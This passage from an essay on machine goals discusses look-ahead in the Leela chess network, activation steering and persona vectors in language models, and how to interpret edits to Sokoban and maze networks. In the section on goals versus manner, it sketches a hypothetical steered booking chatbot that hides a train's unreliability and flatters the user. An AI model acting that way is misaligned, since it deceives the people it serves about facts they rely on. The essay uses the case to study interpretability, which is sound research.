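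So the network's choice of move partly depends on what it would do later. Jenner and colleagues showed this for only one line of play per puzzle, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternatives and that it can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

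These experiments located the network's representations of moves, but not a goal of winning that the network uses to judge them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a reason to doubt that such a goal has full control. They worked out which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quiet move. The network's look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles.

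The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 percent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. These ratings don't quite contradict the network's choice, because it produces them only when given the later positions as input. But as with the critic in CoinRun, someone who took this output for the network's goal would often mispredict the network's move.

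Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers had learned to favor safe moves. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's moves. The network then solved 71.7 percent of a large set of these puzzles. Before the edit, it had solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the best version of the edit, it solved 519 of the puzzles it had missed but failed 129 that it had solved before.

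The preference for safety isn't necessarily a fault, because puzzles reward boldness. A player that uses the second-to-last layer's move is rated about 1670, while the full network is rated about 2268, so whatever the last layer does is very useful overall. The edit made the network bolder, but if the network was trying to do anything, it was presumably still trying to win.

### Steering language models

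Many researchers now edit language models in a similar way, which they call *activation steering*. The most common method starts with two sets of texts, such as replies that are very agreeable and replies that aren't. A researcher records the model's activations on both sets and computes

*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

While the model generates text, a researcher changes its activations from *h* to *h* + α*v*. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it.

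A *persona vector* is a vector of this kind for a personality trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can produce one automatically from a short description of the trait. They can also combine several vectors, or use one to monitor or suppress a trait that further training accidentally introduced. One group made ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions.

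Steering can have large effects. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) tested models that write code. Without steering, the models tended to use certain programming languages and libraries when the request didn't mention any. Steering often almost completely determined which ones CodeGemma-7B used, but its effect on Llama3.1-8B was weaker and less consistent.

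*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions and used steering vectors to try to change which one it followed. The best vector had an overall success score of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect. It scored 0.97 on one of the eight changes but no more than 0.65 on two others. A different vector best showed which instruction the model would follow, but it was poor at changing that choice. Steering with it scored only 0.156 and made the model refuse requests and repeat itself.

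*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the two sets of activations are further apart. This is compatible with the previous result because the study compares different behaviours. Some behaviours can be easier to steer because their activations are well separated, even if the direction that separates them best isn't the best one to add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering also works better when the individual pairs of examples differ in similar directions. When they don't, adding the average difference can push some of the model's answers the wrong way.

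*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that steering a model by disturbing its internal representations can also make its writing less fluent or its reasoning worse. If a steered model loses competence, perhaps its aims and skills share activations, as in Carlsmith's example of the soft-hearted farm worker. Or perhaps the edit was crude and pushed the activations to values that the later layers never received in training.

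### A new goal or a new manner?

Suppose a developer adds a vector for agreeableness to a chatbot that is booking a train. If the chatbot books the same train but apologises more, the vector has changed its manner. If it also hides that the train is often late, praises the user's choice of dates and avoids asking useful but annoying questions, it may have acquired something more like the goal of being liked.

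Outcome devaluation could help distinguish these cases. The developer could tell the chatbot that this user can't stand flattery. A chatbot that flattered people in order to be liked should stop, while one that simply had a flattering manner might carry on. We would also have to check that the chatbot had understood her, as an experimenter checks that the rat no longer eats the pellets.

A study that measures only whether the trait appears in the model's answers can't distinguish a goal from a style of answering. The programming languages and libraries are means of completing a task, like the routes in Sokoban. An instruction is closer to a goal, but the conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides* concerned things like verb tense and whether to write a list. A model that switches from past to present tense hasn't obviously changed what it is trying to achieve.

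*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a change in the odds that a model gives to a concept. For example, adding 2 to the log odds of a behaviour would raise its probability from 50 to 88 percent, but only from 1 to 7 percent. On this account, the model's other tendencies remain and compete with the new one. Changing the 5 in program A to a 2 is different, because nothing in the program still favours cell 5.

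*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the most effective steering vectors come from activations recorded when a model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text where the behaviour merely appears. So a good steering vector captures more than how the behaviour looks in text. But being about to do something is different from aiming at an outcome, since a person can be about to apologise without wanting anything from it.

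For now, activation steering looks more like changing a model's tendencies than replacing its goal. A Fodorian could still say that a tendency such as agreeableness consists of many small desires. To support this, she would have to show that the steered model chooses different actions in different situations because those actions lead to the same outcome.

### When an edit works, and when it fails

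A successful edit doesn't always show that the researcher has found a goal. In the Sokoban network, edits to the channels that hold the next move were the most reliable, succeeding 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for edits to the channels for the paths of boxes. The next-move edits work better because they are closer to the output, where an edit can change the move without changing a goal. An edit is better evidence of a goal if it is further from the output and changes a series of actions that the network works out itself.

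A large enough edit can also produce behaviour through a mechanism the network never normally uses. Mini and colleagues chose the size of their single edit by trying different values on one maze. Their experiment with activations from other mazes is better evidence, because the network had produced those activations itself.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test. A single direction that reliably controls a behaviour should produce it when added and suppress it when removed. Each of the maze network's two vectors passes only half the test. Perhaps adding the cheese vector does nothing because the network has already fully detected the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector does nothing because other parts of the network also lead it to the corner.

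Failed edits are harder to interpret. The network may not represent the goal at all, but there are several other possibilities:

- It may have other copies of the representation, as the maze network apparently does. If someone changes one copy, the rest can still guide the network, much as Alice's second desire would have taken her to the office.
- The researcher may have edited the wrong thing. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect the player in Sokoban, edits based on a probe worked 20.7 percent of the time, while edits to the channels themselves worked 53.2 percent of the time. The probe had also picked up channels that merely tended to be active at the same time.
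- The network may not be using the representation at that moment. Even the direct edits often failed because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.
- The network may restore the old value. The Sokoban network carries its activations over from one step to the next, but it also updates them each time, so a single edit could wear off. Bush and colleagues repeated part of theirs at every step.
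- A later layer may override the result, as happens to the correct moves in Leela.

A made-up calculation shows how much the reliability of an edit matters. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a network stores a certain goal in one place. An edit would redirect the network 60 percent of the time if the goal is stored there and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. If the edit works, the probability that the goal is stored there rises to 92 percent. If it fails, the probability falls only to 30 percent. But if the edit would work 95 percent of the time on a goal stored there, a failure would reduce the probability to 5 percent.

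Researchers therefore need to show that the same method can find and change goals in networks whose goals they already know. Otherwise, a failure isn't informative. They can also compare each edit with a change to the network's input. Mini and colleagues knew that their edits were incomplete because moving the real cheese worked better. Researchers can't make this comparison for a goal that never varies with the input, such as reaching the corner.

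If a network turns out to hold many copies of a goal, that counts against the idea that the network stores its goal in a single slot. It also makes retargeting harder, since an engineer would have to change every copy. It doesn't count against Fodor's view, because his desire box is a role rather than a place.

If a goal is tacit, by contrast, each edit should change only one local piece of behaviour, as in program B. If researchers with good tools kept finding that every edit changed a network's behaviour in only one kind of situation, that would be evidence that the network has many separate rules and no representation of the goal they serve.
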